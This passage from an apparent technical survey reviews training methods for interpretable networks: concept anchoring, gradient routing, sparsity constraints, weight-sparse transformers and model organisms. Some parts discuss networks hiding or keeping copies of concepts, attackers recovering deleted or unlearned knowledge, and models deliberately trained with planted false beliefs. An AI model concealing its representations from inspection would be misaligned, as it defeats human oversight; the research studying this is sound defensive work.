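Deletion sets to zero all the weights that write to or read from the red dimension. The network still rescales the remaining latent vector to length 1, so (5, 0.1, 0, 0) becomes (0, 1, 0, 0), and red comes out as some other colour. The expected error for a random colour is 1/3.

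The table shows how much the error rose in the networks that Fraser and Wielopolski selected. Without any intervention, the errors were all close to zero.

| Colour | Attraction only: suppress | Attraction only: delete | With repulsion: suppress | With repulsion: delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

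When training used only attraction, deletion also destroyed cyan, because the network had put cyan at the opposite end of the red axis. Suppression left cyan intact because it acts only on vectors that point towards red. To make deletion selective, Fraser and Wielopolski added repulsion terms that cleared the axis early in training, then faded while the anchor pulled red into the empty space.

They also confined vivid colours to two dimensions and then deleted both dimensions. The errors for red, lime, cyan and purple rose by 0.16 to 0.33, but black, grey and white still came out correctly.

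These results are for the best networks. To choose one, Fraser and Wielopolski discarded every run that another run beat across three measures (selectivity, reconstruction and how well the latent space matched the plan), then took the most selective of the rest. Selectivity is the share of the variation in error that a colour's similarity to red explains, so a high value means the error increases most for red, less for orange and hardly at all for blue. For suppression, the chosen network scored 0.99 and the average over all 60 runs was 0.95 ± 0.02. For deletion, the figures were 0.98 and 0.86 ± 0.15. Suppression is therefore reliable in this setting, while deletion depends a good deal on the random seed.

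The calculations above predict how badly red itself comes out, on assumptions about what the decoder does. They give errors of 0.25 and 1/3, slightly below the measured 0.28 and 0.34. Experiments showed no damage to other colours, but the calculations don't set a limit on such damage. They therefore don't support the claim in *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a 2026 post about the method, that this is one of the few methods whose side effects geometry can bound in advance.

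Deletion may also leave traces. The encoder's earlier layers keep their weights, and a red input now produces an unusually short vector before rescaling, like the 0.1 in the example. Fraser and Wielopolski warn that an attacker might use these vectors to find out what someone deleted.

### Why starting with a few colours did harm

*Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* reports that training on all colours from the start gave better and more consistent results than teaching the important ones first and adding the rest later, with the extra loss terms still applied only to labelled examples. In the early staged experiments, training began with six primary and secondary colours, moved on to all hues, and finally included darker and paler colours. The colours ended up in the wrong order in about a quarter of these runs.

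This is probably because the network organised itself around six colours and couldn't easily reorganise when the others were added. The comparison was informal and used one tiny task and an earlier version of the loss. It is evidence against widening the data in stages, but it doesn't rule out training on broad data first and narrower data afterwards, as language model developers usually do.

### Splitting the latent vector by what should change it

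Another way to reserve places is to decide which latent numbers may react to an irrelevant change, such as a phone lying at a different angle in a pocket. Shen, Tu and Shi (2025), in *Structured Contrastive Learning for Interpretable Latent Representations*, divide the latent vector into three groups. Invariant numbers should stay the same, variant numbers should change, and free numbers have no constraint. The extra loss is

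D_inv / [(1 + β · D_var) · D_neg]

Each D is 1 minus a cosine similarity. D_inv compares the invariant numbers of an input and its altered copy, and D_var compares their variant numbers. D_neg compares the input's invariant numbers with those of a different input.

If D_inv = 0.1, D_neg = 0.8 and β = 1, the loss is 0.125 when the variant numbers don't change, and 0.083 when D_var = 0.5. If D_inv reaches zero, the loss is zero whatever the variant numbers do, so the loss has less effect on them as the invariant group improves.

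Shen and colleagues tested the method on recognising six activities, such as walking, from a phone's motion sensor.

| Training | Accuracy | Same answer after rotating the sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.6% | 65.0% |
| Ordinary, with rotated copies added | 84.0% | 94.6% |
| Invariant and free groups | 84.9% | 95.1% |
| Invariant and variant groups | 86.7% | 95.4% |

Most of the improvement came from adding rotated copies, a standard technique. The split may matter even less than the table suggests. In a test with combined rotations, a network with 32 invariant numbers out of 128 reached 87.7%, and one with none reached 87.1%.

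In a second experiment, which used heart recordings shifted in time, the similarity between a recording and its shifted copy rose from 0.25 to 0.91. However, all 256 latent numbers were invariant in this experiment, so it didn't test the split. Neither experiment used all three groups together. The method makes networks more robust to known changes, but it is still unclear whether people can interpret the groups, because they can know that a number changes with rotation without knowing what it encodes.

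### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control where a network learns something without adding a term to the loss. They choose which weights each training example may update. The network computes its output as usual, but on the way back a mask m scales the gradient that passes through a chosen activation a:

a′ = m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

The function *stop* returns *a* unchanged but blocks its gradient. The two parts always add up to *a*, so the output stays the same. With *m* = 1 learning is normal, and with *m* = 0 no gradient flows back through *a*.

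One of the method's developers used this to build a variational autoencoder for handwritten digits with ten latent numbers, one per digit. For a picture of a 7, gradients could reach the encoder only through the latent number reserved for 7. After training, picking the largest of the ten numbers identified the digit 92.6% of the time. The reconstructions were not very good, and getting a well-behaved network took several training runs. Some runs encoded a digit as a large negative number, so the developer added a ReLU to prevent negative values.

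Gradient routing isn't just a loss in disguise, because in general no loss function has these updates as its gradient. Take a network that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. For the input (1, 1) with target 1, the squared error is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², and we let it update only w₁. For the input (1, 3) with target 0, the squared error is (w₁ + 3w₂)², and we let it update only w₂. The two slopes that training follows are

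- for w₁: 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1)
- for w₂: 6(w₁ + 3w₂)

If both were slopes of one smooth function, the slope for w₁ would change with w₂ at the same rate as the slope for w₂ changes with w₁. The rates are 2 and 6, so no such function exists. Training therefore doesn't minimise a total loss, and there is no λ to set, although a badly chosen mask can still make the network worse at its task.

Masks alone don't always keep information separate. Cloud and colleagues also split a 32-number encoding in half, routing digits 0–4 to one half and digits 5–9 to the other, and penalised the sum of the encoding's absolute values to make the halves specialise. A new decoder trained on the second half alone reproduced 5–9 but produced almost the same image for every 0–4. This is a stricter test than checking which values in the encoding are largest, because an ordinary autoencoder trained on only five of the digits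 can reconstruct the other five quite well.

### Routing in language models

For language, gradient routing has more direct evidence than anchoring. Cloud and colleagues trained a transformer with 303 million weights and chose one coordinate of its residual stream for California. Wherever the next word was "California", they blocked the gradients through all the other coordinates in layers 6 to 18. Of all the tokens' output vectors, the one for "California" aligned most closely with that coordinate. Those for tokens such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also near the top, although only "California" had been routed. Adding a number to the coordinate made the model write about California.

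Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related material "absorption". Their explanation is that once the reserved place holds something useful, the network also uses it on unlabelled text. This lowers the error on that text, which weakens the training pressure to learn the same thing elsewhere in the network. If they are right, routing can work even when people missed some of the text they should have labelled, a case where deleting the labelled text before training fails.

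*Gradient Routing* tests this on children's stories with a 28-million-weight model. The experiment routed stories about forests and trees to extra neurons and then removed those neurons. When only some of these stories had labels, routing removed more of the model's ability to predict them than filtering out the labeled stories before training. When all of them had labels, filtering made that ability hardest to restore by retraining. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, someone replying about this experiment concedes that performance suffered a lot and suggests masking weights instead of activations.

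Cloud and colleagues (2024) routed 20 words connected with virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers of their largest model, which had 0.7 billion weights, and then deleted those neurons. This raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary text, so the initial damage wasn't specific to virology. After a short period of retraining on ordinary text and then on two virology examples, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology texts and 0.03 higher on ordinary text. The gap between these increases barely shrank when they left the 20 words out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than its ability to produce those words. However, an increase of 0.18 is a partial loss of knowledge, and a determined attacker would retrain on more than two examples.

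Newer work targets behaviour rather than knowledge. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) trains a language model by reinforcement learning with two adapters, which are small sets of added weights. When a detector flags an answer as unintended behaviour, training blocks the update to the "retain" adapter and doubles the update to the "forget" adapter. Developers can then switch off the forget adapter and run the model with only the retain adapter. The detector must still catch enough of the behaviour for the forget adapter to absorb the rest.

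### Whether anchoring would transfer

Nobody has published a test of Sparse Concept Anchoring in a transformer. The work published in workshop proceedings in April 2026 covers only the colour networks, and *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* lists testing it in transformers as the most urgent next step.

The California experiment is the best reason to think anchoring could work, because it shows that a language model can learn to use a place chosen in advance and that related concepts gather there. But the experiment used routing, which blocks learning elsewhere for the labelled words. An anchor loss only attracts labelled examples to a place, so a network can satisfy it and still keep a second copy of the concept in other coordinates.

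The colour experiments hardly test for this. Colours have three dimensions, and so do directions in a four-dimensional latent space, so there is little room for a second copy of red. A residual stream of 768 dimensions has much more room. Later layers could also use attention to recover a deleted concept from other tokens. Fraser and Wielopolski raise both the residual stream and attention as possible ways around an anchor.

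A common objection to using interpretability in training is that it teaches networks to hide what they represent. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* replies that anchoring never penalises a network for representing a concept and only suggests where to put it. This is a fair reply to the worry about pressure to hide concepts, but even without that pressure, a network can keep a copy of an anchored concept elsewhere if it has spare capacity and some use for the copy.

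It is also unclear how much extra training and tuning anchoring needs. The colour networks needed a long training run for such a simple task, and the version with repulsion used ten hand-set points in its schedules to anchor a single concept. Each further concept adds loss terms that can conflict with one another. According to the post, the overhead will probably be modest in large models, but it includes no measurements from them.

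Labelling may be the hardest part of anchoring concepts in a language model. Fraser and Wielopolski suggest labelling whole passages automatically and applying a weak anchor loss to every token in them, since their method worked well with noisy labels. But the noise in the colour experiments was mild, because wrongly labelled colours were usually close to red. A passage about deception consists mostly of words unrelated to deception, such as "the" and "yesterday", and an anchor loss on every token would pull their representations towards the deception direction too.

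## Sparsity constraints on activations and weights

Training a network to be sparse doesn't require labelled examples, as anchoring a concept does, because sparsity can be measured by counting the nonzero activations or weights or adding up their magnitudes. If only a few units are active for each input, a person has only those few to interpret. Sparse weights leave each unit with only a few connections, so a person can trace what determines its value and what that value affects.

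### Why an L1 penalty produces exact zeros

The L1 penalty on a list of numbers is the sum of their absolute values. The L2 penalty is the sum of their squares, and the L0 penalty is the number that aren't zero. To compare the three, suppose a network has a single weight w, the task loss is (w − a)², and we add one of these penalties multiplied by λ = 1. The table shows the w that minimizes the total loss for each penalty.

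| Best w for the task alone (a) | With L1 | With L2 | With L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose a weight w has a task loss of (w − a)² and a penalty of either λ|w| (L1) or λw² (L2). When a is 0.3 and λ is 1, raising w slightly above zero lowers the task loss at a rate of 0.6 but raises the L1 penalty at a rate of 1, so w stays at zero. The L2 penalty has a slope of 2w, which is zero at w = 0, so the first small increase in w adds almost nothing to the penalty. In general, L1 sets w to zero whenever a is between −λ/2 and λ/2, while L2 only shrinks it to a/(1 + λ).

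The L1 penalty also shrinks the weights that stay nonzero, as the second row shows. The L0 penalty doesn't, but it is the same for a weight of 0.001 as for a weight of 5, so its gradient is zero at every nonzero weight and gradient descent can't reduce it directly.

### Few active units

The simplest way to make a hidden layer sparse is to add λ Σ|hᵢ| to the loss, where hᵢ is the value of unit i. Suppose a layer has to distinguish pictures of cats, dogs, cars and nothing at all. Two units can do this with (1, 0) for cats, (0, 1) for dogs, (1, 1) for cars and (0, 0) for nothing, but then the first unit responds to both cats and cars. The penalties for the four pictures add up to 4λ. With three units, each kind of object can have its own unit, and the penalties add up to 3λ. The penalty therefore favours units with one meaning if the layer has enough units.

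As with sparse autoencoders, training also has to limit the size of the next layer's weights. Otherwise, the network could lower the sparsity penalty just by shrinking its hidden values and increasing those weights to compensate.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to get sparser MLP layers by changing the activation function instead of the loss. Their function, SoLU, is

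SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4. SoLU turns the first into (3.79, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. A feature that lies along one neuron therefore keeps most of its strength, while one spread evenly over four neurons loses three quarters.

With this change alone, language models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm, which rescales a vector to a standard size, after SoLU removed this disadvantage in models with up to about 50 billion weights. Some of the researchers then looked at the text that most strongly activated each of 600 neurons, without knowing which type of model it came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if they could, within a minute or two, find one rule that explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers,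 SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%.

The LayerNorm also creates a problem because it cancels out the sum in SoLU's denominator. Multiplying the LayerNorm's whole input by a positive number doesn't change its output, so the rest of the network receives the same values as if the layer had computed xᵢ · exp(xᵢ). The denominator makes spread-out features look small to a person inspecting the neurons, but the LayerNorm can restore them to full strength. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU may make some features easier to read while hiding others. They later became more pessimistic about their test too, because a neuron can have one meaning when it is strongly active and several when it is weakly active.

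A newer design sets an exact limit on the number of active neurons. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight largest activations for each token. They scored neurons by having a language model describe what activated each one, then use the description to tell passages that activated it from passages that didn't. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

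| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 87% |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 67% |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | 61% |

The dense model of the same width scored much lower, so most of the improvement came from sparsity, not the extra neurons. A sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as a dense model to match its loss. But a formula that Korznikov and colleagues fitted to 35 models suggests that reducing the number of active neurons further, from 64 to 8, requires a layer only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. All these models were tiny, so there is no reason to expect the exact figure to hold for large ones.

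A network with sparse activations can still have dense connections. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in ordinary language models give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do. But each neuron reads from and writes to every coordinate of the residual stream, which makes it hard to follow a computation from one neuron to the next.

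### Charging connections by their length

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced brain-inspired modular training, which encourages networks to use few connections and keep them short. It gives every neuron a position in a plane and adds this penalty to the task loss:

λ Σ d · |w|, where d = A · |x − x′| + y

Here w is the weight of a connection, x and x′ are the horizontal positions of the two neurons, and y is the distance between layers. With A = 2 and y = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.05 if one neuron is directly above the other, and 0.45 if they are 0.4 apart. With A = 0, all connections have the same length and the penalty is an ordinary L1 penalty on the weights.

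Gradient descent can change weights but can't move neurons, so every 200 steps the program tries swapping the positions of important neurons with those of others in the same layer. Each neuron keeps its connections, so a swap can shorten them without changing the network's output.

The resulting networks are sparse enough to draw. One network was trained to compute two formulas that share no variables, x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³, and it formed two separate parts, one for each formula. Another network learned to add numbers modulo 59, and its number embeddings formed circles in pairs of coordinates. Earlier studies had needed PCA to find such circles, because nothing in their training favoured one set of axes over another.

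The drawing of the clock network shows three modules feeding into the answer, and Liu and colleagues compare these modules to voters. Removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. A majority vote among three would usually still be correct without one voter, so the modules may instead supply different parts of the answer. Learning how the modules work together takes an ablation, even though the drawing makes them easy to find.

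Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%. The error rose about eightfold on one of the three sets of formulas and about elevenfold on another, but stayed small. All the experiments ran on a laptop processor in at most two hours.

### Holding most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, applied a much stricter limit to language models. At OpenAI, they trained transformers on Python code while holding most of the weights at exactly zero. Each training step has two parts:

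1. Update all the weights in the usual way to lower the prediction error.
2. In each weight matrix, keep a fixed number of the largest weights, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero.

If the program keeps the two weights with the largest magnitudes out of (0.9, −0.05, 0.3, −0.7), the result is (0.9, 0, 0, −0.7). A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if an update makes its magnitude larger than that of a kept weight. The program keeps every weight at the start of training and steadily reduces the number it keeps over the first half. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The program applies a milder rule to activations, keeping the largest quarter of the values at each point in the network.

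This is a constraint, so the loss contains no sparsity term and there is no λ to choose. Gao and colleagues set the exact number of nonzero weights. The constraint doesn't shrink the weights that remain, although the ordinary weight decay used in training does. They also tried a penalty based on a smooth approximation of L0, which gave a slightly higher prediction error at every level of sparsity.

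The pentagon from the second section shows why using fewer nonzero weights might reduce superposition. Storing five features as a pentagon in two dimensions takes at least nine nonzero weights out of ten, because at most one of the five directions can lie along an axis. With only five nonzero weights, one per feature, every feature has to lie along an axis, and two axes have only four directions. A sparse model therefore needs to be wide. If we widen the layer to five dimensions and still allow five nonzero weights, each feature can have its own axis.

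### The circuit that closes a string

To check whether these models are easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. The nodes of a circuit are neurons, attention channels, and places where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. The edges are the nonzero weights between nodes.

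The search gives every node a switch and freezes any node that is switched off at its average value over the training data. Gradient descent adjusts the switches to lower the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes left on. Each switch is a step function, which has no useful gradient, so the search uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

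At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. Removing only a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The clearest example closes strings. Python code can put a string in single or double quotes, but the closing quote has to match the opening one. A circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges does this almost perfectly:

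1. The opening quote's embedding writes to one coordinate of the residual stream for a single quote and to another for a double quote.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these coordinates. One is positive for either kind of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's value to find the opening quote, and copies the second neuron's value from there.
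4. A positive value raises the score of a closing double quote, and a negative value raises that of a single one.

Attention gives each earlier token a share proportional to the exponential of its match score. If the opening quote scores 5 and ten other tokens score 0, the quote gets e⁵ / (e⁵ + 10), or 94%, so the copied value is almost entirely its own. (These scores are invented.)

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. If this explanation is right, the model should miss the nesting in long lists, because two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. Unmatched brackets in a comment before the list also caused errors in the sparse model, as the explanation predicts.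 These results are better evidence of understanding than the circuit's size, because they concern inputs that the researchers hadn't used to find the circuit.

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. They could only partly explain the third, which tracks a variable's type. Even in the string circuit, some nodes respond to other things elsewhere in the training data.

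### Circuits that pruning can invent

A search that can switch off almost any part of a model might find a circuit that the full model doesn't use. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) tested this on small models trained on simple stories. The main result partly held up, as sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two language tasks, but on a third only some of them did, and the difference was smaller.

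He then invented a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when Rita was at the store", the model should continue with "when" if the name is female and "is" if it is male. No story follows this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that chose the correct word more than 95% of the time. A sensible version of the task, choosing between "she" and "he", took about 10 nodes.

In another task, the right pronoun matched the gender of the first of two names, and the prompts used in the search always contained one male and one female name. A circuit could therefore succeed by picking the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second name's. Many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the right answer on 81% of such prompts, so it must have been using a different method.

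One cause is normalisation. Switching off most nodes shortens the vectors, and normalisation then amplifies what remains. When Drori kept the normalisation factors at their original values, the circuits became much larger. He also set inactive nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which may produce more faithful but larger circuits. His conclusion that the search is flawed doesn't extend to training with sparse weights. His results don't undermine the bracket circuit, whose predictions held in the full model, but they mean that a small, readable circuit is weak evidence until someone tests it on new inputs.

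### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study when a single nonzero weight in an MLP layer matters across the whole range of text the model trained on, instead of searching for circuits. They set the weight to zero and record where the predictions change most. A language model then proposes up to 100 short programs that might describe those places, such as "the token is a number between 200 and 299".

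A weight passes the test if restoring it only where its description applies recovers at least 75% of the loss increase caused by removing it, and restoring it only where the description doesn't apply recovers at most 25%. For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it only where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.002, that recovers 80% of the increase. If restoring it only where the description doesn't apply lowers the loss to 2.009, that recovers 10%, so the weight meets both thresholds. The description must also apply to no more than half of all tokens, because otherwise "every token" would pass as a description.

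| Model | Passed on one new sample of text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories (Drori) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories (Drori) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models make the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training data. Under the stricter test, the sparse one had about six times the share of interpretable weights as the other. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed. These results support the claim that sparse training makes weights easier to interpret, and they don't rely on the search that Drori criticises. But the great majority of nonzero weights still failed, and passing the test only means that we know when a weight matters, not what it does.

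### The price of sparse weights

In a model of a given total size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Gao and colleagues found that increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved predictions and made circuits smaller, as the pentagon example would suggest. Training for longer also improved predictions but generally made circuits larger.

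Despite the improvement with size, Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, the survey by Barez and colleagues still describes this as a challenge.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, for both training and use, as dense models of similar ability. One reason is that graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks, but only about 60 trillion in the circuits better suited to scattered weights. Another is that training has to calculate updates even for weights that are currently zero. Drori's version of the code trains about three times as fast, which is a small gain compared with the extra computation required. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse networks will never be as efficient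 as dense ones, so they consider it infeasible to train leading models this way.

Another approach, which takes less compute, is to remove weights from a network after ordinary training. Zhang (2026) tried this on image-recognition transformers in *Sparse but Not Simpler*. Removing 70% or 90% of the weights divided the remaining ones into more clearly separated groups. But the circuits behind the networks' decisions, which originally contained 15% of all nodes on average, contained slightly more nodes after the removal. They contained fewer weights only because the whole network did.

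This raises a doubt about the sixteenfold figure, which counts edges. Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in most of his comparisons, so the advantage of sparse training probably doesn't come only from counting edges. Zhang's networks also differ in their task and keep far more of their weights. His results are evidence against assuming that pruning brings the same benefits as sparse training, but not against sparse training itself.

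### Bridges to existing models

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes two ways to reduce the compute needed for sparse models: training them more efficiently and extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at extraction by training a sparse model alongside a frozen dense one. They placed a pair of small translators, called a bridge, before every attention and MLP step. One translator converts the dense model's latent vector into the sparse model's, and the other does the reverse.

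Three extra loss terms keep the two models' latent representations matched. The first penalises errors in translating between them. For the second, the dense model runs up to some layer, its latent vector is translated, and the sparse model computes the remaining layers. This term penalises any difference between the resulting predictions and those of the dense model alone. The third does the same with the order of the models reversed.

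A person can then find a readable coordinate in the sparse model, change it and translate the change back to the dense model. Gao and colleagues gave a four-layer dense model some code with a string opened by a double quote. They set the sparse model's quote-type coordinate to its value for a single quote. Translating this change to the dense model sharply raised the probability that it would close the string with a single quote. In a second task, they tried to make the dense model treat a line ending in "return True" like one ending in "while True", which needs a colon. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

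Both edits show that a readable coordinate in the sparse model corresponds to a direction that affects the dense model. They don't show that the dense model computes its answer by the same steps, because the bridges compare the two models only between steps and only through their outputs. Gao and colleagues suggest applying bridges to large models on narrow but important kinds of text, such as text involving deception or refusals, because a sparse model that covers everything a large model can do would take too much compute to train.

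## Testing whether trained-in structure is real

Every loss in the preceding sections rewards a proxy for interpretability, such as sparsity, independence or agreement with a label. Training improves the proxy in whatever way is easiest, which may leave the network no easier to understand. For example, a concept score can match its label and still leak other information. In a recent experiment, a penalty intended to make units either clearly on or clearly off switched most of them off.

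### A penalty that switched units off

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, built language models from units that work like logical statements. Each MLP layer computes two lists of numbers between 0 and 1:

A = σ(W_a x)

B = σ(W_b x)

Here σ is the logistic function. The layer then combines matching entries into A·B ("A and B") and A·(1 − B) ("A but not B"). If A is 0.9 for "number" and B is 0.2 for "price", the results are 0.18 and 0.72, so the token is probably a number that isn't a price. The values that attention moves between tokens have the same form.

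A value of 0.5 is hard to interpret, so Oskin added a crispness penalty, v(1 − v), for every value v in A and B. It is 0.25 at v = 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. The average of v² is the variance plus the square of the mean μ, so a unit's average penalty is

E[v(1 − v)] = μ − (var + μ²) = μ(1 − μ) − var

A unit can therefore reach zero either by switching between 0 and 1 or by staying at one of them all the time. For example, suppose a unit detects numbers, which make up 10% of tokens. Doubling the input to σ pushes the unit's outputs closer to 0 or 1, while subtracting 4.4 from the input on every token keeps its output close to 0 throughout.

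| Unit | Value on numbers | Value elsewhere | Variance | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.058 | 0.090 |
| Sharpened | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0.086 | 0.012 |
| Almost off | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.010 |

The unit that is almost off has the lowest penalty. The task loss only weakly protects this unit, because the next layer's weights can adjust to work without it. The unit also rarely recovers, because σ is nearly flat where its output is close to 0, so the gradient through it is tiny.

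Oskin calls a unit selective if more than half its values are within 0.1 of 0 or 1 and its variance is at least 0.003. With the crispness penalty on the MLP layers, only 2% of their units were selective, and most of the rest were constant. Perplexity on the LAMBADA word-prediction test rose from 153 to 240 (lower is better).

The repair is a variance floor, an extra penalty of

max(0, 1 − var/0.003)

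for each unit. It is about 0.7 for the unit that is almost off and zero for the other two. A unit that is fully on for 1% of tokens and off for the rest has a variance of 0.0099, so the floor doesn't force rare detectors to fire more often. Oskin then let each MLP unit learn how far to use its logical operation and how far to use an ordinary activation function, with a charge for the ordinary one.

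| | Crispness alone | With variance floor | With learned mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective MLP units | 2% | 25% | 78% |
| Selective attention units | 20% | 45% | 50% |
| LAMBADA perplexity | 240 | 144 | 143 |

Oskin reports that the final model predicts text about as well as a conventional one.

### Checking the repaired model

The variance floor uses the same threshold as the definition of "selective", so the rise to 78% partly measures how well training satisfied the loss term. The definition can also accept poor detectors. A unit that is 0 on 88% of tokens and 0.3 on the rest has a variance of 0.0095 and counts as selective, although it never comes close to 1. Many real units have variances just above the threshold, so the percentage counted as selective can change by tens of points between two checkpoints of the same training run.

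Measurements that the loss didn't directly reward are better evidence, and here their results are mixed. The logit lens alone gave a nameable category for the output of only 38.7% of the MLP units. Adding a lens fitted to each layer raised this to 65.3%. So a unit can respond decisively to something that has no obvious name.

Removing any single "A and B" unit barely changed the loss, but removing all of them raised it by 0.65. In the first layer, restoring four directions recovered 95% of the block's effect, because many units had the same few functions. Near the output, a similar recovery took about 256 directions. Using logical units therefore didn't give every concept its own unit. Variance was also a poor guide to importance. In one late layer, restoring the pattern with the most variance recovered only 3.7% of the loss.

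Oskin also edited units to promote particular words and measured how much the predictions changed on tokens where the edited unit was inactive. This side effect was 184 times smaller than in a conventional model in layers 6 to 8, but only 1.4 times smaller in the first three layers. The logical units thus confined the effects of edits to fewer tokens, but the total change over all tokens was not much smaller, at 0.019 compared with 0.026 for the conventional model. Units whose outputs were easier to name were, if anything, worse places to edit.

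Measures of interpretability can move in opposite directions. After "The cat is much bigger", the conventional model's prediction of "than" had about 1,200 effective contributors, compared with about 31 in Oskin's model. Adding a further penalty on correlations between units reduced the number to about 15, but also lowered the share of selective units from 78% to 62%. Predictions that depended mostly on attention still had hundreds of contributors.

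All these results come from single training runs of models with 125 million weights, and none of the measurements tests whether people can predict what the models will do.

### Comparing with a network that has learned nothing

Some of the automated scores in earlier sections used "detection", in which a language model uses an automatically written description of a unit to pick out the passages that activate it. In "fuzzing", the model receives passages with certain tokens marked and classifies whether those tokens activate the unit. The older "simulation" method, which takes more compute, predicts the activation on every token and correlates the predictions with the real values.

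In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing. They then scored the interpretability of 100 directions from each autoencoder. In many settings, particularly in the larger models, the trained and random networks had similar fuzzing scores. Their reconstruction scores were often similar too.

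This is possible because a random network still processes the same token consistently. For example, a direction might respond only to the token "Tuesday", so the description "the word Tuesday" would be correct. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, the scores fell almost to chance.

The trained and random networks did differ in how many tokens a direction responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 bits if all of a direction's activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. Entropy tended to stay low in the random networks but rose with depth in the trained ones, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties.

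The study covers one family of models and doesn't show that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. But a high average score alone is weak evidence that a method has found something the network learned. Comparing trained and random networks follows the same logic as testing attribution maps on random weights. Testing a training loss also requires a comparison with the same architecture trained without the extra term, because only that can show whether the term made the difference.

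### The same behaviour, planted in different ways

Researchers also test interpretability tools on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to behave in some unusual way. Because the researchers know the behaviour, they can check whether a tool finds it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the result depends on how the behaviour is trained in.

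They chose three harmless behaviours: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained these into two small models, OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it, using up to seven methods. The methods used example conversations, documents describing the behaviour, or pairs of answers with one marked as better. Most added the behaviour after the model's normal training. Integrated training, the most realistic method, instead changed some of the data in OLMo's original preference training, or in a similar stage for Gemma.

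A stronger behaviour might be easier to find, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the amount of training until the models in each group showed the behaviour about equally often. In almost all cases, the rates on new prompts were within six percentage points of the integrated model's. The researchers then applied activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the J-lens to 61 models.

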